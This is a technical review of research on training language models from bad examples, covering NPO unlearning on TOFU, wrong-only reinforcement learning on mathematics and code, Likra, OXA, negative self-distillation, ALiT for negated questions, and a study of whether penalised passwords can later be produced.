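NPO's weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen below its probability under the reference model, whereas the unlikelihood and linear penalties depend on how likely a token is now. NPO therefore gives full weight at the start even to a bad answer that the model almost never gave. Penalising such unlikely text causes the most squeezing. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes in its related work that later variants have reconsidered the reference model.

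### Forgetting invented authors

The main test of NPO in 2024 was TOFU, a dataset about 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers on each. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-2-7B-chat trained on all 200 and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They then tested statistically whether its behaviour on the forgotten authors differed from that of a model trained only on the others. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

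On the 1% task, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then declined sharply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, its p-value never reached the 0.05 needed to pass. The strongest method was NPO with a maximum-likelihood term on the remaining authors. It alone passed at 10% while keeping most of the model's general ability, and it also passed at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its p-value was about 0.001 until the researchers raised the weight of the likelihood term to 5. With a weight of 12, it passed even when the model had to forget 90% of the authors.

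These results depended heavily on good examples. On the 10% task, raising the likelihood term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the likelihood term preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts that fill them.

A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference. The main comparison used each method at the point in training where its p-value was highest. Finding that point requires the retrained model, which developers would not normally have.

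The model usually replaced the forgotten facts with invented ones. One fictitious author had an occupational therapist for a father and a meteorologist for a mother. After NPO training, the model's answer was a blacksmith and a midwife. This counts as successful unlearning, because a model never trained on facts about the author would probably also give an invented answer, but it would be a failure if the aim were to reduce false statements. Using DPO with "I don't know" as the good answer had a different drawback, since the model then also answered that it didn't know who the first American president was.

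NPO has since become a widely used baseline for unlearning, according to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*.

### Learning mathematics from wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples several solutions to each problem, and the program scores each one as correct or wrong. Training usually raises the probability of the correct solutions and lowers that of the wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models with each of these two changes alone.

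The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B, a general model whose optional long chain of reasoning was turned off. The training problems were 7,500 competition questions from MATH. Each batch contained 1,024 prompts, with eight sampled solutions for each. In the wrong-only runs, the program discarded every correct solution, and the update penalised the rest.

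The comparison included two standard methods that use both good and bad examples. GRPO compares each solution's score with the average of its group. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the score and weights each token by how far the outcome differs from the prediction. Both limit how far one batch of samples can change the model.

Zhu and colleagues measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. To estimate it, they sampled n solutions to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

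1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all within 256 attempts, so it falls if training makes the solutions too similar to one another.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, on the MATH test set and two other competitions.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC 2023, k = 1 | AMC 2023, k = 256 |
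|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Penalising wrong solutions, without training on any correct ones, raised Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 percentage points, to within a point of PPO and GRPO. Training on correct solutions alone gave similar accuracy, but the model then solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. Its outputs also quickly became less varied, while the model trained only on wrong solutions kept almost all of its original variety.

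The results at k = 256 are not very decisive, because only a few problems separate the models on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the wrong-only model solved 16, GRPO 15, the untrained model 14 and PPO 13. On AMC, which has 40, PPO and GRPO each missed one. According to the abstract, wrong-only training improves on the untrained model at every k up to 256, but the two are level at 256 on MATH and AMC. The evidence that wrong-only training preserves variety is stronger than the evidence that it lets the model solve more problems.

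The comparison with PPO and GRPO was also not quite equal, because those two methods included a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. This penalty made the one-sided runs worse, so Zhu and colleagues left it out of them. All the runs included a small bonus for varied output, so even the wrong-only loss did more than penalize wrong answers.

On Qwen3-4B, training only on wrong solutions reached 94.0% on MATH at k = 1, and GRPO reached 93.9%. The same model scored 94.5% without further training when it could use its long reasoning mode. Penalising errors therefore seems to have brought out an ability that the model already had. Training on correct solutions did not bring it out, and it lowered Pass@k on two of the three tests.

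### Why a model's own errors are safer to penalise

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital by sampling one token, and training applies the gradient ascent penalty whenever that token is "Sydney". Each such update pushes "Sydney" down by 1 − p_b and every other token k up by p_k. But the model samples "Sydney" only with probability p_b. Averaged over all samples, the pushes are:

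- on the bad token: −p_b(1 − p_b)
- on every other token k: +p_b p_k

These pushes are identical to those of the linear penalty. When "Sydney" has probability 0.01, the average push on it is a hundredth of the push from gradient ascent on a fixed set. The penalty fades because the model produces fewer examples of the error.

Zhu and colleagues obtain the same expression, but they present it as the push from one sampled answer. Their training loss divides a token's current probability by its probability at sampling, so the first update on a sampled token has the full gradient ascent push of −(1 − p_b). A rare error therefore still causes a large update when it is sampled, although the average update is small.

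Sampling also protects harmless tokens in longer answers. Let w_k be the probability that an answer turns out wrong if token k comes next, and let w be the average of these probabilities over all tokens, weighted by how likely each token is. Wrong answers that contain k push it down by 1 − p_k, and wrong answers that continue with another token push it up by p_k. Adding these up gives an average push on token k of

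p_k(w − w_k).

A token loses probability only if it makes an error more likely than average. In this invented case, a model is partway through a solution and w is 0.44:

| What the next token begins | Probability | Chance of a wrong answer | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sound step | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.120 |
| a slip | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.108 |
| a restatement of the problem | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.012 |

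Punctuation that doesn't affect the outcome has w_k equal to w, so the average push on it is zero. But with a fixed set of bad texts, every pass pushes down the probability of every full stop in them, and only a separate likelihood term can offset this.

### What the averages leave unexplained

This calculation explains why training only on wrong answers need not collapse, but it predicts no difference from training only on correct ones. Every sampled answer is either correct or wrong, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises that of correct answers by the same amount. If each update used fresh samples and weighted them equally, the two methods would have the same average update.

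Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how an update changes the probabilities at a single token. Rewarding one correct solution lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including other correct solutions, whereas penalising a wrong solution raises the probability of the alternatives. This is true of one update, but the asymmetry disappears when updates are averaged over all the solutions the model might sample.

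Correct-only training loses variety and wrong-only training does not, probably in part because individual updates vary around their average, although the experiments did not test this. Suppose a model always solves a problem, by either of two equally likely methods. In correct-only training, the average update is zero, but each sampled solution raises its own method's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. Chance imbalances can build up until one method crowds out the other. Wrong-only training makes no update on this problem, so the model keeps both methods. Real training also averages each loss over the solution's length and reuses each batch for several updates, so the average updates from correct-only and wrong-only training are not exactly equal in practice.

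On problems that the model never solves, correct-only training does nothing, while wrong-only training keeps making updates that average to zero. Each update lowers the probability of the latest error and raises the probability of other likely answers, which are usually also errors.

This suggests why the starting model has to be capable. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight solutions contains no correct one 99% of the time. In the single-token case, the average push towards the correct answers totals only 0.001, so random changes outweigh it. When all the scores in a group are equal, GRPO avoids these random changes by giving every solution a weight of zero.

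### Replications on other models and tasks

The positive result has held up only in part. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the separation on three models. They compared against DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both correct and wrong solutions.

| Starting model | Wrong solutions only | Correct solutions only |
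|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | improved, but less than with DAPO | improved, but less than with DAPO |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning got worse | reasoning got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | no steady progress, then garbled characters | sharp drop, then recovery by guessing answers without reasoning |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, wrong-only training only matched DAPO at Pass@32. The second model in the table had already learned long chains of reasoning from a larger model's solutions, so its decline shows that wrong-only training can fail even when the starting model is capable.

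Tang and colleagues confirmed that training only on wrong solutions keeps outputs more varied. It did worse on the training problems than training only on correct solutions, but better on held-out problems. When they varied the relative weight of correct and wrong solutions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, held-out results were best when correct solutions had half the weight of wrong ones.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, investigated when this and other surprising results hold. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, using Pass@k before training to measure how well a model already knew a task. Training on wrong answers alone helped mainly on tasks the model was already good at. On other tasks, it helped keep outputs varied but did not reliably improve accuracy. Standard reinforcement learning did work on unfamiliar tasks, raising Qwen's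 accuracy on one collection of puzzles from 1.5% to 42.6%.

Qwen models may also have seen some of the test problems in pretraining. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each problem in a subset of the MATH test, it completed 21% of the problems word for word, compared with 4% for Llama. They still think prior ability matters more than memorised problems, because random rewards, another of the surprising results, also helped on tasks that showed no sign of memorisation. The AIME 2025 problems appeared after the release of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so memorisation is unlikely to explain that part of the 2025 result.

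Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong solutions alone. They found no such decline when they kept the correct solutions at a tenth of the weight of the wrong ones, so even a weak likelihood term on good answers seems to be enough to prevent it. This version also matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH at k = 1 and reached 96.7% at k = 256.

### When only the bad labels are reliable

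Leaving out the good examples makes more sense if their labels are unreliable. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain errors. Xu and colleagues found that between 21% and 73% of Qwen3-4B's solutions that passed the available checks were wrong, depending on the task. Rewarding every solution that passes would therefore reward many errors. Rejections were more reliable. Those based on tests or explicit constraints were always right, and when the model itself looked for errors, 96% of its rejections were right.

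Their method, negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), applies the NPO loss to the rejected solutions. It multiplies the loss by the share of the group's 16 solutions that passed, which is the only way it uses the passing solutions. If none passed, there is no update, which removes the random changes on problems too hard for the model. On a problem where 2% of solutions pass, all 16 fail about 72% of the time.

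NPO's own weight is unlikely to have the same effect here. With a fixed set of bad examples, r falls as training continues and the updates shrink. A model that samples its own errors keeps producing new ones, to which it currently assigns fairly high probability, so r often stays near or above 1. Xu and colleagues found that both plain NPO and plain wrong-only training did worse than their weighted version on the training task and on other coding tests.

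The table shows the percentage of CodeContests programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved. "Mostly wrong solutions" is the method of Zhu and colleagues that gives correct solutions a small weight.

| Training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| mostly wrong solutions | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

These gains at large k are much bigger than those in mathematics. At k = 1, however, NOPO barely improved on the untrained model, and on a second programming benchmark it was slightly worse. GRPO was clearly better for producing a single answer, even though its training labels were unreliable. NOPO is useful when there is a way to pick the correct solution from many attempts, which requires better checks than those used in training.

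NOPO also depends on catching enough errors. Code tests flagged over 80% of the wrong solutions, but the model's own checks on olympiad problems flagged only 9% to 13%. GRPO beat NOPO at k = 16 only once, with Qwen3-8B on the olympiad problems.

### Where penalties lead over a whole training run

The pushes describe one update, but many updates together can have a different effect. *Understanding Negative Learning* examines whole training runs with a method called endpoint probing. The researchers take the finished model's answers to held-out prompts as endpoints, then test at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the loss was moving the model towards those answers.

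Let L_end be the average of minus log P over the endpoints. For any part L of the training loss, the score at a checkpoint is the inner product

⟨∇L_end, ∇L⟩.

A small step of size η that reduces L lowers L_end by about η times this score, so a positive score means that this part of the loss makes the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, the likelihood and penalty parts of a loss can be scored separately at the same checkpoint. For DPO and PPO, the scores matched the actual effect of one step almost perfectly.

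*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* reports the following pattern:

| Method | Part that raises good answers | Penalty on bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | none | towards the final answers throughout |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | towards the final answers | no clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | towards them early, away later | away from them early, towards them later |
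| PPO and GRPO | towards the final answers | away from them, offsetting the other part |

In the NPO runs, on the 5% TOFU task with two small Llama 3.2 models, the score stayed positive at every checkpoint. This shows that a penalty alone can steer a model consistently towards particular answers that don't appear in the loss. The consistency is more informative than the average score, which was almost certain to be positive. If the steps are small and follow the gradient, the scores over a whole run add up to the total fall in L_end. L_end normally does fall, because a finished model normally gives its own answers more probability than the original model did, and under NPO only the penalty can produce that fall.

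In DPO, the penalty helped determine the final answers only late in training and only on prompts from a different dataset. A part with a negative score could still be useful, since removing the penalty early or the likelihood part late lowered the model's win rate. The researchers therefore tried a version of DPO that starts with all the weight on good answers and gradually moves it to bad ones, ending with bad examples alone. It beat ordinary DPO on the models they tested, over three runs each.

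In PPO and GRPO, the penalty mostly cancelled the movement towards the final answers. The paper interprets this as keeping the model exploring. That fits the greater variety in the wrong-only experiments but does not prove that exploring finds better answers. The total score for PPO was slightly below zero, which is hard to reconcile with a run that reached those endpoints. Something the score leaves out, such as how the optimiser rescales gradients, may have contributed to the movement.

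These opposing effects are compatible with the success of wrong-only training. In that setting, as in NPO, the penalty has no other term to offset, and the model may end up with different answers. Also, raising the probability of correct answers is equivalent to lowering that of wrong ones only when every answer is simply right or wrong, and the PPO runs used graded scores from a reward model. The effect of a penalty used alone therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect when combined with a likelihood term.

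## Which bad examples, and which of their tokens, teach the most

Bad examples sampled from the model itself are errors it was likely to make. Developers who use a fixed dataset have to choose which bad examples to include. A wrong answer can be nearly right or nonsense, and most of the words in a nearly right answer are harmless.

### What wrong answers contain

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured how much a model can learn from wrong answers without a penalty. Their method, Likra (short for "likelihood ratio"), adds two sets of trainable parameters, called heads, to one frozen language model. They train both heads by maximum likelihood, the positive head on questions with correct answers and the negative head on questions with wrong ones, so the negative head learns to make wrong answers more probable.

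To answer a multiple-choice question, Likra scores each option by

log P₊ − log P₋,

where P₊ and P₋ are the option's probabilities under the positive and the negative head. It then picks the option with the highest score.

Bayes' rule explains why this should work. If the heads have learned how correct and wrong answers are distributed, the odds that an option is correct equal P₊/P₋ times the same constant for every option. The positive head's probability alone depends on both whether a phrase is correct and how common it is. For example, the question "Which substance is a compound?" might have "table salt" as the correct answer and "salt water" as a wrong one. Suppose the positive head gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, and the negative head gives them 0.01 and 0.06. "Salt water" has the higher probability under the positive head, but the ratios are 2 for "table salt" and 0.5 for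 "salt water", so Likra picks "table salt".

Hamdan and Yuret tested this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right ending for a short text. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | ARC, untrained | ARC, correct answers | ARC, Likra | HellaSwag, untrained | HellaSwag, correct answers | HellaSwag, Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
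| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

On ARC, each doubling of the number of correct answers raised the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning by less than one percentage point on average, while doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates, raised Likra's accuracy by nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a model cannot learn much science from so few wrong answers, so it must already have known most of the correct answers.

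Likra reached similar accuracy when the untrained model replaced the positive head, so training on correct answers added little. The steepness of the curve is a poor measure of what each example teaches, because the models start at different accuracies. Before training, the two heads in this version are identical, so every option ties and Likra's accuracy is at chance, while the ordinary model already gets 60% right. Some of the steep rise may only make up for that lower start. Comparing final accuracies avoids this problem.

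When its positive head is untrained, Likra gives the highest score to the option whose log-probability rose least, or fell most, as the negative head learned wrong answers. If that training were one small gradient step, a gradient ascent penalty would change every log-probability by the same amount in the opposite direction. Likra would then rank the options by how much one step of the penalty would have raised them. Over hundreds of steps the two methods diverge, because the maximum likelihood loss has a minimum and gradient ascent has none. Likra also uses the wrong answers to train only the negative head, not the model that would write text. The results show that wrong answers contain useful information, but a penalty inside one model may not extract it as cleanly. Hamdan and Yuret tested only multiple-choice questions because generating text from two heads is difficult.

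### Near misses and unrelated text

To find out which wrong answers help most, Hamdan and Yuret trained the negative head on three kinds. For "Which substance is a compound?", examples were:

- "salt water", a wrong option for the same question
- "reduce the energy requirements", a wrong option for a different science question
- "is playing the piano", an ending from HellaSwag

More plausible wrong answers gave higher accuracy, but Likra reached about 70% on ARC even with the HellaSwag endings, compared with 66% from correct answers alone. A head trained on unrelated text presumably still gives common phrases more probability than rare ones, so dividing by its probability would remove some of the bias towards common phrases. If so, part of Likra's gain comes from taking this ratio and doesn't depend on the head learning which answers are wrong.

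On test questions, training on correct answers made the correct options more likely but barely lowered the probability of the most likely wrong option. Training the negative head on near misses, without any correct answers, sharply raised the probability of wrong options and lowered that of correct ones. The head evidently learned something from wrong answers such as "salt water" that applied to other questions.

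A head that separates good examples from bad ones could be detecting factual errors or a style of writing. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so a head that recognised machine-written text would score well without understanding the story. ARC is better evidence because its wrong options come from school tests, though a head could still learn how test writers phrase them.

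*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) also favors near misses, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning to use as bad examples. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) fine-tunes models on wrong reasoning by ordinary maximum likelihood and finds that this can improve performance on subjects outside the training data. A wrong solution may contain many sound steps, and a penalty on the whole text would lower the probability of those steps too.

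### Penalising confident wrong solutions

Mu and colleagues applied the near-miss idea inside a single model. Their method, OXA (offline exploration-aware fine-tuning), prepares a model for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It chooses both good and bad examples by perplexity:

- The good examples are 50,000 correct solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, that the model being trained finds fairly surprising. Their perplexities centre on 2.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one, and longer solutions get priority.
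- The bad examples are 50,000 wrong solutions to which the model gives the lowest perplexity. They come from a version of the model that had trained on a small set of DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

The method uses maximum likelihood to make good solutions more probable and token-level unlikelihood to make bad ones less probable. Mu and colleagues also trained models on the good examples alone, so we can separate the effects of the two losses. The table gives average scores in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@k uses 128 attempts per problem on five of them and 64 on the sixth.

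| Training | 1.5B, Pass@1 | 1.5B, Pass@k | 7B, Pass@1 | 7B, Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random good examples | 20.2 | 64.0 | 35.7 | 76.6 |
| chosen good examples | 26.2 | 69.0 | 38.8 | 80.6 |
| chosen good examples and penalty | 25.6 | 69.4 | 37.0 | 79.1 |
| random good examples, then reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 62.9 | 37.8 | 75.8 |
| chosen good examples, then reinforcement learning | 28.4 | 68.2 | 41.3 | 76.6 |
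| chosen good examples and penalty, then reinforcement learning | 29.0 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 74.5 |

According to the abstract, OXA raises Pass@1 by about 6 points and Pass@k by about 5 on the smaller model. Choosing better good examples accounts for all of the Pass@1 gain and nearly all of the Pass@k gain. Adding the penalty lowered Pass@1 by 0.6 points and raised Pass@k by 0.4 on that model, and it lowered both on the 7B model.

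Mu and colleagues base their argument for the penalty on reinforcement learning. The penalised models began that stage with more varied output and improved faster. At 7B, Pass@1 rose by 4.3 points with the penalty and 2.5 without it, which only brought the penalised model level with the other. Pass@k ended 2.1 points lower with the penalty. At 1.5B, the penalised model was ahead by 0.6 points on both measures. Each result comes from the checkpoint that scored best on AIME 2024, one of the six benchmarks, and differences this small could easily change in another run.

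The penalty was also extremely weak. At a perplexity of 2.5, a typical token in a good solution has a probability of about 0.4 and gets a push of +0.6. Mu and colleagues used an α of 0.0001, so no token in a bad solution can get a push stronger than −0.0001. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of penalising confident errors more strongly.

Choosing bad solutions with low perplexity may have weakened the signal further. A solution has low perplexity when most of its tokens are predictable. These can be routine algebra and stock phrases, while the mistake itself may be a token the model found surprising. In that case, the unlikelihood loss penalizes the routine text most. The ablations vary the good solutions but do not compare low-perplexity bad solutions with randomly chosen ones, so the rule for choosing bad solutions remains untested.

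The evidence for choosing among good examples is much stronger than for choosing among bad ones. Training on the most predictable correct solutions gave a Pass@1 of 18.1% on the 1.5B model and 30.4% on the 7B model, both lower than with random selection. Trained on 150,000 chosen solutions with no penalty, the 7B model nearly matched one trained on 2.6 million mathematics and 1.3 million programming solutions.

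### A careless prompt that marks bad tokens

Negative self-distillation, the method of Pei and colleagues, tries to find the bad tokens inside a solution without checking whether its answer is right. One update works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem.
2. It also writes a short description of a student with a bad habit that would spoil this kind of solution, such as skipping a check.
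3. A frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of each token in the solution twice, once with the plain problem (p_ref) and once with the description added (p_neg).
4. The loss penalises a token only if the description made it more likely.

The weight of the penalty, called the gate, is G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref). A token's penalty is G/(2 − p), where p is the token's current probability in the model being trained.

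The fraction is the sigmoid form of the unlikelihood loss described earlier. Its slope with respect to p is 1/(2 − p)², and raising the token's logit changes p at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two and reversing the sign gives the push on the token:

−G p(1 − p)/(2 − p)².

The full loss adds 0.01 · p_ref log(p_ref/p) for each sampled token, a term described as an estimate of the KL divergence from the frozen copy. Only p depends on the parameters being trained, so this term has the same gradient as maximum likelihood on the model's own token, weighted by 0.01 p_ref. It pushes the token's logit up by 0.01 p_ref(1 − p).

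Suppose a model solving x² = 9 writes "x = 3" and omits −3. The table gives invented probabilities for two tokens in that solution and one token in a different solution, at the start of training, when p equals p_ref.

| Sampled token | p_ref | p_neg | Unlikelihood | With the gate | With gate and sigmoid | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless ("=") | 0.99 | 0.995 | −0.99 | −0.005 | −0.00005 | +0.00005 |
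| slip ("3") | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.50 | −0.150 | −0.033 | −0.031 |
| useful ("check") | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | +0.002 |

Plain unlikelihood pushes the equals sign down twice as hard as the slip. With the gate alone, the push on the slip is about 30 times as strong as the push on the equals sign, and the sigmoid raises that ratio to nearly 700. The full loss pushes a sampled token down only if G exceeds 0.01(2 − p)², a threshold between 0.01 and 0.04 depending on p. It pushes all other sampled tokens up slightly.

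Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on problems from MATH without using the answers. They turned off the models' long reasoning mode and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7B model (95% interval 0.7 to 4.0), 7.5 for the 4B model (5.4 to 9.5) and 6.0 for the 8B model (4.0 to 7.9). None of the three baselines gained more than 1.9 points on any model. One of these baselines trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the correct solution.

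These gains are smaller than those from letting the model reason at length. On AIME 2025, training raised the 4B model from 20.4% to 31.3%, while the untrained model scored 69.1% in its long reasoning mode. Training may have partly restored this kind of reasoning, since the model's use of words such as "wait" rose from 3.6 to 7.5 times per response. In long reasoning mode, training added 3.0 points on average, and more than half of that came from a 12-point gain on OlympiadBench. The untrained model had scored lower on that benchmark with long reasoning than without it, which is unusual and suggests that cut-off responses or answer formatting may have affected the comparison.

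It is less clear that the gate finds reasoning errors. When Pei and colleagues replaced the description of a careless student with a random Wikipedia passage, the results on the 4B model remained competitive. In a variant that treats the loss as a reward signal, the Wikipedia passage produced larger gains than the tailored description on all three models (5.0, 5.9 and 5.8 points, against 2.5, 5.1 and 2.8). Since a passage on an unrelated subject doesn't describe any particular reasoning flaw, the gate may simply mark tokens that become more likely when the model is given distracting text.

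Measurements of the gate support the same conclusion. Pei and colleagues divided its average value on "style" tokens, such as punctuation and connecting words, by its average value on mathematical tokens. The ratio was 3.4 for the tailored description and 2.6 for the Wikipedia passage. Two alternative weightings had higher ratios, 3.9 and 5.4, and Pei and colleagues take this as evidence that the gate filters well. But a ratio above 1 means that an average style token still gets a larger penalty weight than an average mathematical token.

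The ablations do not show which part of the loss produces the gains. Without the term that pushes tokens up, training became unstable and collapsed at around step 120. There is no benchmark result for a model trained without the gate or without the sigmoid. A run without the penalty would also be useful, because the upward term has its own effect. At the start of training, a true KL term would have zero gradient, but the upward term, averaged over the tokens the model might sample, favours those that were already likely. This can make the model more confident, which can by itself improve accuracy on a single attempt. Greater confidence is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts also rose, by 7.2 to 9.7 points.

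### When similar answers fall together

A penalty on the right token can still train the wrong behaviour if the model generalises from it too broadly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When eight recent models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. Models did this more often when they were more confident in their original answer.

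This gives a clean test of training losses because the bad token is known exactly. "Madrid" is good after the plain question and bad after the negated one, and almost any other city would be an acceptable reply. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B-IT on about 15,000 pairs of plain and negated questions from PopQA, a factual dataset. They compared four losses:

- Unlikelihood penalised the original answer after the negated question, with a coefficient of 0.01.
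- Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of an answer taken at random from another question of the same type.
- DPO used that random answer as the good one and the original answer as the bad one.
- Their own method, ALiT (adaptive logit inversion training), gave the model a target probability for every token in the vocabulary.

All four included a strong term that kept the model's answers to plain questions close to its answers before training. The table gives results in percent. Each value in the columns for answers that were both changed and of the right kind is the product of two of the paper's figures.

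| Training | Changed | Right kind, if changed | Changed and right kind | Variety | Changed and right kind, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.1 | 99.7 | 58.0 | 90.9 | 45.4 |
| unlikelihood | 99.95 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 75.2 | 51.6 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 52.2 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 8.0 | 85.7 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 82.9 |

Unlikelihood almost eliminated the repeated answers, but nearly half of the new answers were of the wrong kind, such as a reply that isn't a city. On PopQA, the model gave an acceptable kind of new answer less often than before training. General benchmarks would not have shown this, since the unlikelihood model's average score on them fell by only 0.1 points.

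The calculation for a single token predicts a better result, because lowering "Madrid" should raise "Paris" and other likely cities the most. But across the training set, the bad answers to questions about capitals are all cities, so a model with shared parameters can reduce the loss on all of them by making cities in general less likely after a negated question. Unlikelihood has no good example to counter this. Yoon and colleagues did not test this explanation. CRINGE, which raises a likely alternative for each bad token, might have helped, but it was not among the baselines.

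DPO did have good examples of the right kind, yet it performed even worse on PopQA. Likelihood displacement would explain this, but the paper doesn't report the log-probabilities that would confirm it. The comparison may also be unfair to DPO, because Yoon and colleagues applied it to the instruction-tuned model without first fine-tuning on the good answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning had the opposite fault, keeping the right kind of answer but giving the same one almost every time. "Variety" is the share of answers other than the most frequent one within a category, so 8% means that a single answer made up 92%. Training on randomly chosen good answers could cause this even if it succeeded. The model would learn to spread its probability evenly over many cities, and greedy decoding would always pick whichever city was slightly more probable. When the most frequent answer was also the one to avoid,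 the model usually repeated it, and fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

ALiT builds its target from the change that the word "not" already makes to the model's logits. It multiplies this change by the smallest factor of at least 1 that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by a required margin. The margin is the original answer's lead on the plain question, so answers the model is more confident in need a larger correction. For example, suppose "Madrid" and "Paris" have logits of 10 and 6 after the plain question, and 8 and 7 after the negated one. Negation changed them by −2 and +1, and the required margin is 10 − 6 = 4. Multiplying both changes by 8/3 gives target logits of about 4.7 and 8.7.

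The other cities get targets too, so the loss doesn't encourage the model to lower them all along with "Madrid". ALiT has the best balance of results in the table, but the paper also reports that it changed 67% of answers when the original answer wasn't the alternative the model rated most likely and 40% when it was. Both figures are hard to reconcile with overall rates of 85% and 97%. The method also relies on negation already moving the logits in a useful direction, so it would not transfer directly to bad examples that lack such a contrast.

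### What a model can learn from text it is trained to avoid

Near misses teach a model to separate answers it already knows. A bad example can also contain something the model doesn't know, such as a leaked password or a security flaw, and penalising that text may teach the model the content. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could later produce such content even though training had only penalised it.

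The experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. Of these, 2,560 served as bad examples, each repeated 60 times. Training had three phases:

1. Maximum likelihood on other random passwords, after the word "regular", taught the model the format. At this point it could do no better than give each of the 26 tokens a probability of 1/26.
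2. DPO used new random passwords as good examples and the 2,560 as bad ones, also after "regular". To avoid the bad passwords, the model had to memorise them.
3. Maximum likelihood taught the model to write 95% of the bad passwords after a different word, "reverse". DPO continued to penalise all 2,560 after "regular".

The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, never appeared as good examples after either word. Roger measured their probability after "reverse". If the model had learned a general rule that the passwords it avoids elsewhere should follow "reverse", it would apply the rule to these too.

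The effect was very small. At the best point in the third phase, the average probability per token was about 0.043, which is 13% above the chance level of 0.038. The effect appeared consistently over eight runs (p < 0.0003). Picking the best point biases the measure upwards, but random passwords measured the same way stayed just below chance.

The model guesses single password tokens 13% more often than chance, although the abstract describes this figure as applying to passwords. Over a password's 16 tokens, the advantage compounds to about seven times chance. The probability of guessing a whole password by chance is about 2 in 10²³, so the model would still essentially never write one.

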